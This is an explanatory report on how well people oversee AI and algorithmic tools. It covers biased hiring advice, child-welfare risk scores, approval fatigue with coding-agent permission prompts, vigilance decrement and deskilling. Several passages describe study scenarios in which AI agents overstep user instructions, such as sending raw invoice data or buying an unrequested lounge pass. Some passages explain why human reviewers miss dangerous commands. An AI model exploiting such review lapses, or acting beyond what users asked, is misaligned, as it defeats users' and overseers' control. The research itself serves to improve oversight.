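| Advice | Share of advice favouring white candidates | Share of participants' choices with a white majority |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
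| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

When the AI's advice was moderately biased, participants' choices matched it almost exactly. When it was severely biased, they still followed it in about nine cases out of ten. Results for low-status jobs were similar: participants chose a majority of white candidates in 85% of choices when severely biased advice favoured white candidates, and in 14% when it favoured the others.

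The 90% figure is the share of selections with a white majority, not the share of advice that people accepted. A white majority means two white candidates and one other, so even a participant who took every recommendation still interviewed someone from the other group. At 90%, a qualified white candidate had about a 95% chance of an interview, and an equally qualified candidate from the other group had about a 55% chance. The ratio is 0.58, far below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule used in US employment law. Without AI, both groups had a chance of about 75%.

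The analysis covers 1,526 of the original 2,300 screening decisions. Wilson and colleagues discarded 345 because the participant had chosen the unqualified candidate, so the results describe people who were paying at least some attention. They later removed others because of an error in the advice.

Doubting the advice only partly protected participants from its bias. Those who called the advice unimportant changed their choices by only about 4 percentage points when severe bias matched the stereotype, favouring white candidates for high-status jobs and other candidates for low-status ones. When the bias went against the stereotype, their choices changed by about 49 points, probably because people recognised the familiar bias but missed the unfamiliar one. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach in which people relied less on advice when they noticed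 it was biased.

Some participants took an implicit association test before screening the CVs. The test measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. Among these participants, choices that went against the stereotype rose by about 13%. The evidence is weak, because none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant and participants' test scores did not predict their choices.

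### Recruiters at a Danish job portal

Unlike the European experiment, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) includes the results of the AI alone for comparison. Kaya and Bogers studied 58,765 vacancies over 27 months at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, an AI system recommended 100 people from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could use the list and then search for more candidates, or skip the list and search on their own. They usually contacted 15 to 25 people.

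The researchers divided the share of available women who were selected by the share of available men who were. A ratio of 1 means equal chances, and 0.7 means a woman's chance was 70% of a man's.

| Who made the selection | Vacancies | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone (its top recommendations) | 58,765 | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 21,695 | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who used the list, all contacts | 37,070 | 0.854 |
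| Contacts they took from the list | 37,070 | 0.791 |
| Contacts they found in later searches | 37,070 | 0.876 |

Recruiters working with AI came closest to equality, but this does not prove that using the list made them fairer. They chose when to use it, partly based on the industry and how difficult the vacancy seemed, so the two groups of vacancies may have differed from the start. The advantage over recruiters working alone is also small. The averages differ by 0.041, although the paper's text gives 0.063.

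The comparison within the 37,070 vacancies where recruiters used the list is more convincing. In these vacancies, the ratio was 0.710 for the AI's top recommendations and 0.854 for the people recruiters finally contacted, so the recruiters removed about half of the gap. They did some of this while choosing from the list and more in their own searches afterwards. A reviewer who could only accept or reject the AI's recommendations could not have added the people found in those searches.

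The recruiters achieved this without seeing candidates' names, photographs or gender, which Jobindex had hidden since 2021. Kaya and Bogers suggest that careful reading helped. In the vacancies where recruiters used the list, the ratio was 0.734 for the CVs shown on their screens, 0.783 for those they opened and 0.854 for the people they contacted. The AI may have learned its bias from decisions recruiters made when they could still see names and photographs.

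The researchers compared women and men in the whole database without knowing who was qualified for each vacancy, so a higher ratio is not always a fairer result. Differences between occupations do not fully explain the gap, because men still had the better chance within 85% of the 87 job categories. Contacting more women did not reduce the share of positive replies, so recruiters do not seem to have contacted less suitable candidates to improve gender balance.

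### Why people followed some tools and ignored others

Part of the difference between 55% and 90% arises because the researchers counted different things. The European figure is the share of pairs in which people chose the applicant with the higher grade, and the American figure is the share of choices in which one group had the majority. Measured by an individual applicant's chance of being chosen, a clearly higher grade gave an advantage of 10 percentage points in the European experiment, while severely biased advice gave the favoured group an advantage of about 40 points in the American one. This gap is still large, but smaller than the one between 55% and 90%.

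The American participants also had little reason to disagree with the advice. The qualified candidates were equally good, so participants could save effort by following a recommendation without choosing a worse candidate. The European applicants differed in education, income and other respects, and participants had views about which of these mattered. Before the choices began, the researchers asked participants for these views and showed them their answers in a table, which may have encouraged them to apply their own criteria.

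The type of task may also matter. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that most evidence of automation bias comes from diagnosis, such as a pilot identifying a fault, where a person could in principle find the right answer. Most evidence of algorithm aversion comes from forecasts of what people will do, which are bound to be wrong sometimes. Guessing how many sums a stranger can solve is closer to a forecast, while deciding whether a CV fits a job description involves some of both.

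Other explanations fit less well. The warning about discrimination cannot explain the low figure in Europe, because participants ignored the fair model just as often. Professional experience might explain it, since the Americans were members of the public, but the Americans who had hired people before were no less influenced by the advice. Neither experiment varied the task, the candidates and the type of participant separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

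### Child-protection workers and faulty risk scores

The best-known favourable evidence is older and concerns a simpler system. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave its child-abuse hotline workers, who decide whether to investigate a family, a tool that summarised public records in a risk score from 1 to 20. If the tool predicted a very high risk that a child would be removed from home, it labelled the investigation "mandatory", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop the case.

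A technical fault was later found to have given some cases the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions on 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction, up to the end of 2017. The workers investigated about 45% of reports in both periods, but among cases that the corrected calculation would label mandatory, the share rose from 58% to 71%, so they had not ignored the tool.

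Workers also had not followed the displayed score blindly. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Their suspicions were often justified. Among the cases they investigated in this range, more than half of the families whose displayed score was too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others.

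Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases that the screen labelled mandatory, and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. Some of the wrongly labelled cases may have deserved an investigation for other reasons, since the recalculated score is only an estimate of the risk.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also found that, after the tool arrived, the share of reports investigated fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children, but the tool did not significantly change the racial disparity. Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, studied the same hotline over four years and reached a more favourable conclusion. If the county had followed the algorithm alone, the gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children would have been 20%,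 but the workers' decisions reduced it to 9%.

The two findings are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared workers with the tool to workers without it, while Cheng and colleagues compared workers with the tool to the tool alone. Reviewers can make a biased tool's results fairer and still leave them no fairer than they were before the tool was introduced. An organisation deciding whether to buy such a tool needs both comparisons.

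In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked online participants to predict whether criminal defendants would be arrested again or miss their court date if released before trial. Participants who saw a risk score predicted less accurately than the score alone. Seeing the score also raised their risk estimates more for Black defendants than for white ones. The participants had no experience of the courts and only a short written profile of each defendant.

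### What the helpful cases have in common

The studies differ most clearly in what extra information the reviewers had. The hotline workers heard the caller and could open the original records, which were often correct even when the score was not. The Danish recruiters could search the entire database. In the European experiment, the researchers deliberately gave participants the same six characteristics as the generic model, so they had nothing to check its grades against. The American participants had full CVs, but these contained no reason to prefer one qualified candidate to another.

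De-Arteaga and colleagues also think it helped that the hotline workers had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. They ask whether people who start work after a tool is introduced will do as well. But expertise has to fit the task. Although the European participants were professionals, few HR managers have experience predicting how fast someone can add. Experience may even make people reject useful help. Kaya and Bogers cite research by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua (2022) in which experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI, but did worse than inexperienced ones when they had a better AI.

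There is less evidence on feedback. Participants in the European interviews complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right, and the EU Policy Lab recommends giving reviewers data on their own performance and possible biases. The Danish recruiters could see how many candidates replied positively, and in the vacancies where they used the AI's list, women's relative chances improved over the 27 months. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the recruiters were learning how to use the list. But the AI's recommendations for these vacancies also became more balanced without retraining, so changes in the database may explain some of the improvement.

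Reviewers in all these studies were free to disagree, but those in the American experiment rarely did. Freedom to disagree seems to help when people also have grounds for disagreeing. The hotline workers had to ask a supervisor before dropping cases labelled mandatory, but they still dropped about a third of them. The Danish recruiters could search beyond the AI's list, and the contacts they found on their own after using it were the most balanced.

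## How scrutiny falls as approvals pile up

Step-by-step control at work can require far more decisions from each person than the short European and American hiring experiments did. A coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software for a person, may stop dozens or hundreds of times a day so that the person can click to allow or refuse a command or a file change.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they are approving. This is called approval fatigue, though tiredness is only one possible cause.

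### Fatigue, habituation and expectation

Sustained effort causes fatigue, so a reviewer who has read commands carefully for three hours finds it harder to concentrate on the next one. Psychologists call the resulting rise in missed signals the vigilance decrement. The dominant explanation, according to *Quantitative description of cognitive fatigue in repetitive monotonous tasks* (2026), is resource theory, which holds that attention draws on a limited supply.

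Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring. A reviewer pays less attention to the fortieth identical approval box than to the first, even if they feel fresh. They don't decide to read less and may not notice the change.

A reviewer may also read less because they reasonably expect the next prompt to be harmless. Suppose reading a command takes 10 seconds and repairing the damage from a bad one takes 10 hours, or 36,000 seconds. If reading always reveals the problem, it saves time on average only when more than one command in 3,600 is bad. Someone who knows that the rate is one in 10,000 will usually save time by approving commands without reading them.

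*Counting the Bandages* (2026) gave a similar choice to an AI model that was checking AI-written drafts. The model was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes and a missed error as 10 hours. A full check took 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile only if the error rate exceeded 27/600, or 4.5%. When the model knew the true error rate, it checked either nothing or everything in almost every review, and it switched between the two near the break-even point. Models don't get tired, so fatigue is not the only possible reason a reviewer stops checking when errors are rare.

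This reasoning justifies skipping a check only if the reviewer has good grounds for the low estimate. If one command in 100 were bad, a run of 50 harmless ones would occur about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰), so such a run is far too short to show that the rate is below one in 3,600. Showing that would take nearly 11,000 harmless commands in a row, and the result would apply to the next task only if it resembled the earlier ones.

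All three causes make reviewers click faster and refuse less often. An experimenter could separate the causes by changing one thing at a time and seeing whether scrutiny recovers.

| Change | If the cause is fatigue | If the cause is habituation | If the cause is expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| An hour's rest | Recovers | Partly recovers | Stays low |
| An hour of other demanding work | Falls further | Partly recovers | Stays low |
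| A new design for the prompt, with the same risk | Stays low | Recovers for a while | Stays low |
| Reliable news that bad requests are now common | Rises a little, with effort | Rises a little | Rises sharply |

The causes can also reinforce each other. Someone who expects harmless prompts reads fewer of them closely, so the prompts start to look alike.

### One dangerous command in a coding session

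Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a direct test of whether people read permission prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in place of one ordinary prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the prompt's text was changed, so approving it did no harm.

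Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the dangerous command. An automated classifier, a program that decides whether a command is safe to run, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers blocked only six commands that the classifier allowed. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

That is a steep fall, but it accounts for little of the failure, because reviewers early in a session already missed the command about 83% of the time. If all 1,053 testers had matched the early rate, they would have blocked about 179 commands, 36 more than they did, which would have prevented about 4% of the misses. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends rotating reviewers and training them to recognise signs of fatigue. These measures might prevent the later decline, but they would not help a reviewer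 who misses the command at the start.

Tiredness probably doesn't explain the early misses. Habituation might, if the testers had already clicked through similar prompts for months before the study. Expectation is also plausible, because the testers were working in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, and would have lost nothing if a file were deleted. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. Developers protecting their own work might therefore do better or worse than 13.6%.

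Some testers may also have failed to understand the command. A person who cannot tell what a command does will miss the danger however closely they read. Anthropic's text calls them professional testers, but the caption of a chart that Willison (2026) describes in his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* calls them developers.

The decline within sessions is also hard to attribute. Anthropic does not report how the vendor chose when the dangerous command appeared. If people who click quickly get through more prompts, the group that saw the command late would contain a larger share of careless testers, and that difference would account for some of the decline.

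It would also help to know how often the testers refused harmless commands. If they refused 3% throughout the session, their sensitivity (d′), or ability to tell dangerous commands from harmless ones, would have fallen from 0.93 to 0.24. That would suggest that they had stopped reading or could no longer concentrate. If their refusals of harmless commands instead dropped from 3% to 0.5%, their sensitivity would have stayed at 0.93, and they would only have become less willing to refuse commands. That would fit a growing expectation that the commands were safe.

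### Misses without a long session

Anthropic had an interest in the result, which it published when it made the classifier the default for most individual and team users. However, an independent experiment with a much shorter task also found many misses. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each from an AI agent. Half of the requests were unsafe.

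In one example, the user tells the agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent fills a file called report.csv with raw invoice data and, at a later step, asks to send it to the auditor. A reviewer who is shown only the last request sees an approved recipient and an ordinary file name, and cannot know that the file contains raw data.

The volunteers used four versions of the approval screen, with 20 people assigned to each.

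| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| The same facts, with their combined effect spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

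Reviewers made twelve decisions in about 20 minutes, which left little time for fatigue to build up. Half of the requests were unsafe, so reviewers also had no good reason to expect the next one to be harmless. For those who saw only a short description, the main problem was a lack of information. Sensitivity rose from 1.26 with the first screen to 1.77 with the last, so reviewers became better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones as well as becoming stricter. The difference between the last two screens may be due to chance.

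The extra information roughly doubled the time per decision and raised the workload score, an unweighted NASA-TLX average, by more than half. Someone making hundreds of such decisions might read carefully at first but tire sooner.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

Anthropic says Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. It had earlier put the figure at 93%. The company suggests that many people are clicking by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If so, a careful reviewer would approve most of them too.

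Two reviewers can have the same approval rate even if only one of them reads the prompts. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 prompts ask for something the user would refuse after reading it. A reviewer who reads everything and refuses those 30 approves 97%. A reviewer who reads nothing and refuses 30 at random also approves 97%, but stops only about one of the bad requests on average. Telling the two apart requires knowing which requests were bad, as testers do when they plant a bad command themselves.

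Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they don't approve everything by reflex. But a user may reject a safe plan because they want the work done differently, whereas there is seldom a reason to refuse a command that lists the files in a folder. Plans and previews of file changes also give users the most information, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), while most approval prompts show a raw command on one line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. The gap between 3% and 39% could therefore come from habituation, a reasonable expectation of safety, or prompts that give people too little information to judge.

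Programmers say they read some permission requests carefully and approve others out of habit. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 77% said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected.

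Paying more attention to risky requests is a sensible way to save effort, provided people notice which ones are risky. But most testers in Anthropic's study approved the planted commands, which were clearly dangerous. The survey respondents may be better than the testers at noticing risky requests, or they may overestimate how reliably they do it.

Users can also opt out of approving each step. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the aim of working faster.

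People who see fewer prompts do not necessarily read them more carefully. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group decided on every action. A second group first set rules for categories such as spending and deleting, and then saw an average of 10.9 prompts. When prompted about an excessive action, the second group approved it 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% for the first group.

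The comparison is slightly unfair to the second group, whose members saw a prompt only if they had chosen "ask" for that category. If they had chosen "never", the system blocked the action automatically, so the 66.8% leaves out some of the strictest decisions. Even counting these automatic blocks, the second group stopped fewer excessive actions overall.

### Changes over months and from one task to the next

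In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews made by 400 people over seven months in 2025. These people repeatedly checked code from AI agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

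Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. Fatigue within a single session cannot explain a change over months, because the reviewers had time to rest. They had not become more lenient about everything either, since approval of code written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June in the same projects.

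Better code could produce the same pattern, since a reviewer who finds fewer faults approves more and comments less. Approval rates followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, which is some evidence against steady improvement in the agents as the explanation. But each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the two are hard to separate. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of the code's quality, so their data cannot show whether reviewers let more errors through.

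An experiment with known defects avoids this problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave 36 programmers six tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed an automatic check in two, and passed the check but contained a hidden defect in two. Participants fixed the hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between.

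People have little time to tire within a single task, so the drop fits a return of trust after a success better than fatigue. But only six people contributed to the second figure, and the researchers call the result suggestive. Across all tasks, participants fixed about 40% of hidden defects whether or not they had already seen a visible failure in that round.

The clearest evidence against fatigue as the main cause is that participants fixed more hidden defects later in the session, 51% in the second half compared with 28% in the first. Between the halves, they saw how their solutions to the first three tasks had performed, and one participant said the results had suggested that "there might be a trap". Participants made extra checks in about 91% of the tasks with hidden defects in both halves, but the later checks were better aimed at what could go wrong. Practice with the tasks may also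 have helped.

Participants seldom realised that their scrutiny had failed. They missed 43 hidden defects, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 out of 5 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they did not. Confidence in a result is therefore a poor reason to stop checking, but a reviewer who feels less thorough than usual may have good reason to look again.

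### Accuracy during a session of judging

Experiments tracking people's accuracy as they judge a series of texts have produced conflicting results. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), participants correctly identified fake news 71.2% of the time in their first ten responses and 60.9% in responses 21 to 30. Their accuracy at telling whether AI had written a text stayed at about 56%. The analysis was exploratory and did not account for people who dropped out. If the most capable participants left early, average accuracy would have fallen even without fatigue.

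Participants in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) tried to tell real product reviews from fake ones. As they worked through 50 reviews, they became faster and slightly more accurate but less confident. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) found no clear fatigue effect among people trying to recognise AI-assisted writing.

These results are weak evidence that reviewers don't tire. Accuracy on the product reviews levelled off at around 51.5%, close to chance, so it had little room to fall. Judges of AI-assisted writing also split their choices fairly evenly, at about 46% to 54%. Spotting fake news was the only task in which performance began well above chance, and the only one in which it clearly declined.

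Speed is even harder to interpret. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), people chose which of two social media posts a moderator should review first. They took 31.7 seconds on the first pair and 13.2 seconds on the fifteenth, which the paper attributes to growing familiarity with the task. A translator or programmer who approves suggestions faster in the afternoon may likewise have learned what to look for, so a manager needs to know what share of errors they still catch before treating the faster pace as a warning.

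### Mental fatigue among workers who oversee AI

The broadest evidence on how such work feels comes from a survey of 1,488 full-time US workers by Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy. Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) report the results in a Harvard Business Review article, *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*. They define "AI brain fry" as mental fatigue from excessive use or constant monitoring of AI tools, and they link it to more errors, decision overload and a greater intention to quit.

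About 14% of respondents who used AI said they had experienced this kind of fatigue, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). The workers most at risk used several tools or oversaw several agents. In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, the behavioural scientist Michael Hallsworth cites the survey's finding that a high degree of oversight was associated with 12% more mental fatigue. Respondents who could confidently hand repetitive tasks to AI felt much better, so the strain seems to depend on what people do with AI as well as how much they use it.

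The 12% is a difference in how much fatigue people reported, not an extra 12% of workers exhausted by oversight. The 14% includes everyone who had ever had the experience, so the share who have it on a given day must be smaller.

The cross-sectional survey compared different people at one time instead of following the same people as their work changed, so it cannot show that oversight caused the fatigue. People with demanding jobs may be more tired to begin with and also have more AI to oversee. Exhausted workers may turn to more tools to keep up. Fatigue may also make people remember more of their mistakes, which would make the link between fatigue and errors look stronger than it is. A company could test the effect by randomly assigning employees to different amounts of checking and measuring their fatigue before and after.

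Even a proven effect on fatigue would not show how many errors the workers let through. Reviewers who click without reading may finish the day feeling fine. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people approved the most unsafe requests on the screen with the lowest workload score.

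## Boredom, anxiety and loss of practice

Checking can also suffer when the job demands too little of the reviewer. A reviewer who finds one error in a hundred suggestions has little to do but watch, and someone who no longer does the task may gradually lose the skill to judge it. Fear of blame or of losing the job can then distort the decisions reviewers still make.

### Watching for errors that rarely come

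During the Second World War, British radar operators on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched their screens for German submarines. They missed more submarines the longer they watched, although they were well trained and had strong reasons to pay attention. The Royal Air Force asked for an investigation, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth measured the decline with a simulated display called the Clock Test. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, from the National Academies Press, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session.

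Later experiments confirmed this vigilance decrement. The decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. A reviewer who looks for rare errors all morning without a break may therefore spend most of that time at the lower level of vigilance.

Psychologists disagree about why people's performance falls during long monitoring tasks. Helton and Russell (2015) contrast "underload" theories, which attribute the decline to monotony, with resource theory, which attributes it to depleted attention. *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, 2008) reviews evidence that people find the work hard, which monotony alone would not explain. They report a high workload, ultrasound shows changes in the brain as performance falls, and they finish less engaged and more distressed than they began.

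An experiment with simulated factory inspection comes close to comparing exception review with step-by-step control. In *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* (Grier, Warm and colleagues, 2003), 64 students inspected parts on a screen for 50 minutes. A new part appeared every three seconds and stayed visible for a fifth of a second, and 5% of the parts were damaged. Half of the students pressed a key only when they saw a damaged part, while the other half pressed it only to accept good parts.

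Catch rates fell over time in both groups. Having to accept every part did not make the job easier, as average workload scores were almost identical in the two groups and lay towards the upper end of the NASA-TLX scale. Both groups finished more worried, more distressed and less engaged than people who had sorted playing cards for four minutes.

The catch rate fell less among the students who accepted each part, but the scoring method may have inflated their results. If a student's mind wandered and they failed to press the key, the computer counted a damaged part as caught and a good part as wrongly rejected. This group rejected 15.8% of good parts, compared with 3.0% in the other group, or about 150 good parts over a full session instead of 29. When a system blocks each step until a reviewer accepts it, a lapse of attention is wasteful but safe, unless the reviewer keeps pressing "accept"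 out of habit.

Some of the vigilance decrement occurs because people become less willing to intervene, even though their ability hasn't declined. The National Academies Press chapter reports that false alarms often fall along with detections, perhaps because people learn how rare the signals are. The ability to detect signals falls mainly when they are faint, arrive quickly or have to be compared with something held in memory. A reviewer who has to remember a client's instructions while reading one suggestion after another may face the last two of these difficulties. People who train with frequent signals still detect more of them after the signals become rare.

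People also miss more things when those things are rare, even with plenty of time to look. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled luggage scans. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The target was similarly rare for Anthropic's 1,053 testers, who each saw one dangerous command in a whole coding session.

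A more accurate tool therefore makes its reviewer less reliable, though usually not by enough to cancel the gain. At Wolfe's miss rates, a reviewer checking 1,000 AI suggestions would miss 16 errors if 100 were wrong and 3 if 10 were wrong. The better tool makes a tenth as many errors and leaves about a fifth as many in the finished work. But missing rare errors more often creates a problem for fairness. A mistake that affects only a small group of people will be rare in most reviewers' work, so they may miss a larger share of those mistakes than of common ones.

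### Operators with almost nothing to do

In *Boredom and distraction in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control* (2013), Mary Cummings and colleagues studied a job with even less activity. They ran a four-hour simulation in which software scheduled the work of several unmanned vehicles, and participants had to act only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. On average, participants were distracted for almost half of the session.

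Distraction did not always ruin their performance. The best performer paid attention for most of the session, but the runner-up scored only 1% lower despite being distracted for almost a third of it. He returned to the screen often enough to help the software when necessary.

This strategy works when problems can wait. Under step-by-step control, the same distraction causes only a delay, as long as the reviewer reads the request properly after returning to it.

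Being able to act on a problem can also sustain attention. Wohleber (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, describes an experiment by Parsons and colleagues (2007) in which people watched for threats to an unmanned aircraft. When they could use the mouse to destroy the threats they found, the vigilance decrement disappeared. Reviewers who correct errors themselves might stay alert longer than those who only flag them, but correcting a sentence is less exciting than destroying a target, and reviewers who rarely find errors will have few chances to correct them.

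### Skills and awareness that fade without use

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the longer-term problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, but expect them to take over when the automation fails. Operators then need practised skills and an up-to-date understanding of the process, both of which they used to acquire by running it themselves. The first operators of an automated plant can draw on years of manual work, but their successors lack that experience. Bainbridge concluded that a system that rarely needs intervention may require the most spending on training.

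People can lose their understanding of the current situation much faster than they lose skill. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris showed this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants made navigation decisions at one of five levels of control, ranging from working alone to full automation by an expert system, which is software that applies specialists' rules. At the three levels between, the system gave advice, acted once the person agreed, or acted unless the person objected.

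When the system failed, people with a poorer grasp of the situation took longer to decide for themselves. How much of that grasp people had lost depended on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss mainly to a shift from working through information to passively receiving it. The participants had no time to forget how to navigate, so practice alone would not have prevented the problem.

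Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 such experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. As automation increased, people did better in routine operation and tended to report less workload, but they were less aware of the situation and performed worse when the automation failed. The harm was most likely once the automation moved from helping people analyse information to choosing an action for them.

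Step-by-step control can leave a person to make each decision or only to confirm the software's choice. A loan officer who sees unusual payments highlighted in a file still has to decide whether to lend. An officer who sees "reject" and a button to confirm it has the same legal power, but the software has already made the choice. On the ten-level scale of automation, both officers keep control of every step, but only the first regularly practises deciding whether to lend.

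### Doctors who search with AI

The most direct test of whether AI weakens a professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the live picture. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) summarises a randomised trial in which the software raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

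Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared how 19 doctors at four Polish clinics performed without AI before and after the clinics introduced it. Each doctor had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The clinics introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it only on some days. The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the introduction, and in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI in the three months after.

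At the same time, Poland suspended its national screening programme and the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, so the total number of procedures in the analysis rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have worked faster, but the researchers had no record of how long each examination took. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, also warns that the patients before and after may have differed in ways that the statistical adjustments missed. The two clinics with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period.

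On days with AI, doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the original 28.4%, although that difference could be due to chance. This adds to the doubt, because a loss of unaided skill does not readily explain a lower rate with AI. Busier clinics or different patients could have lowered the later rates both with and without AI.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures and tested them after the AI was removed. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 mm.

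| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with over 1,000 earlier procedures | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier procedures | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more while they had the AI. Neither group's results after the AI was removed differed significantly from their results before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors, who were still using AI on other days, had developed a temporary habit of relying on it. Such a habit would still matter for patients examined without AI, but it is easier to reverse than a lost skill.

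The two studies conflict less than their headlines do. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the 95% confidence interval extends to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish fall. Sánchez considers the Polish finding a signal that needs further testing, because it comes from a single before-and-after comparison. That seems right, and the Norwegian trial is too imprecise to rule the finding out.

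### Doing the work or approving it

These doctors moved the camera, inspected the bowel and decided what to remove, while a tool pointed things out. Work of this kind keeps a person practised and aware of the situation. People also describe approving finished outputs as human control, but that work can be monotonous and still let practice and awareness fade, because the reviewer sees the result without going through the steps that led to it.

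If the Polish finding is correct, doing a task with help protects a person's skill only in the parts they still do themselves. The doctors continued to steer the camera but shared the searching with the software, and their performance fell at searching. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when such software was on. *Ontological deskilling* summarises Heudel and colleagues' account, in which doctors lose skill partly because they move from carrying out tasks to supervising them. A person who approves finished work has moved further towards supervising than the colonoscopy doctors, so their risk of losing skill should be greater, but neither colonoscopy study tested this.

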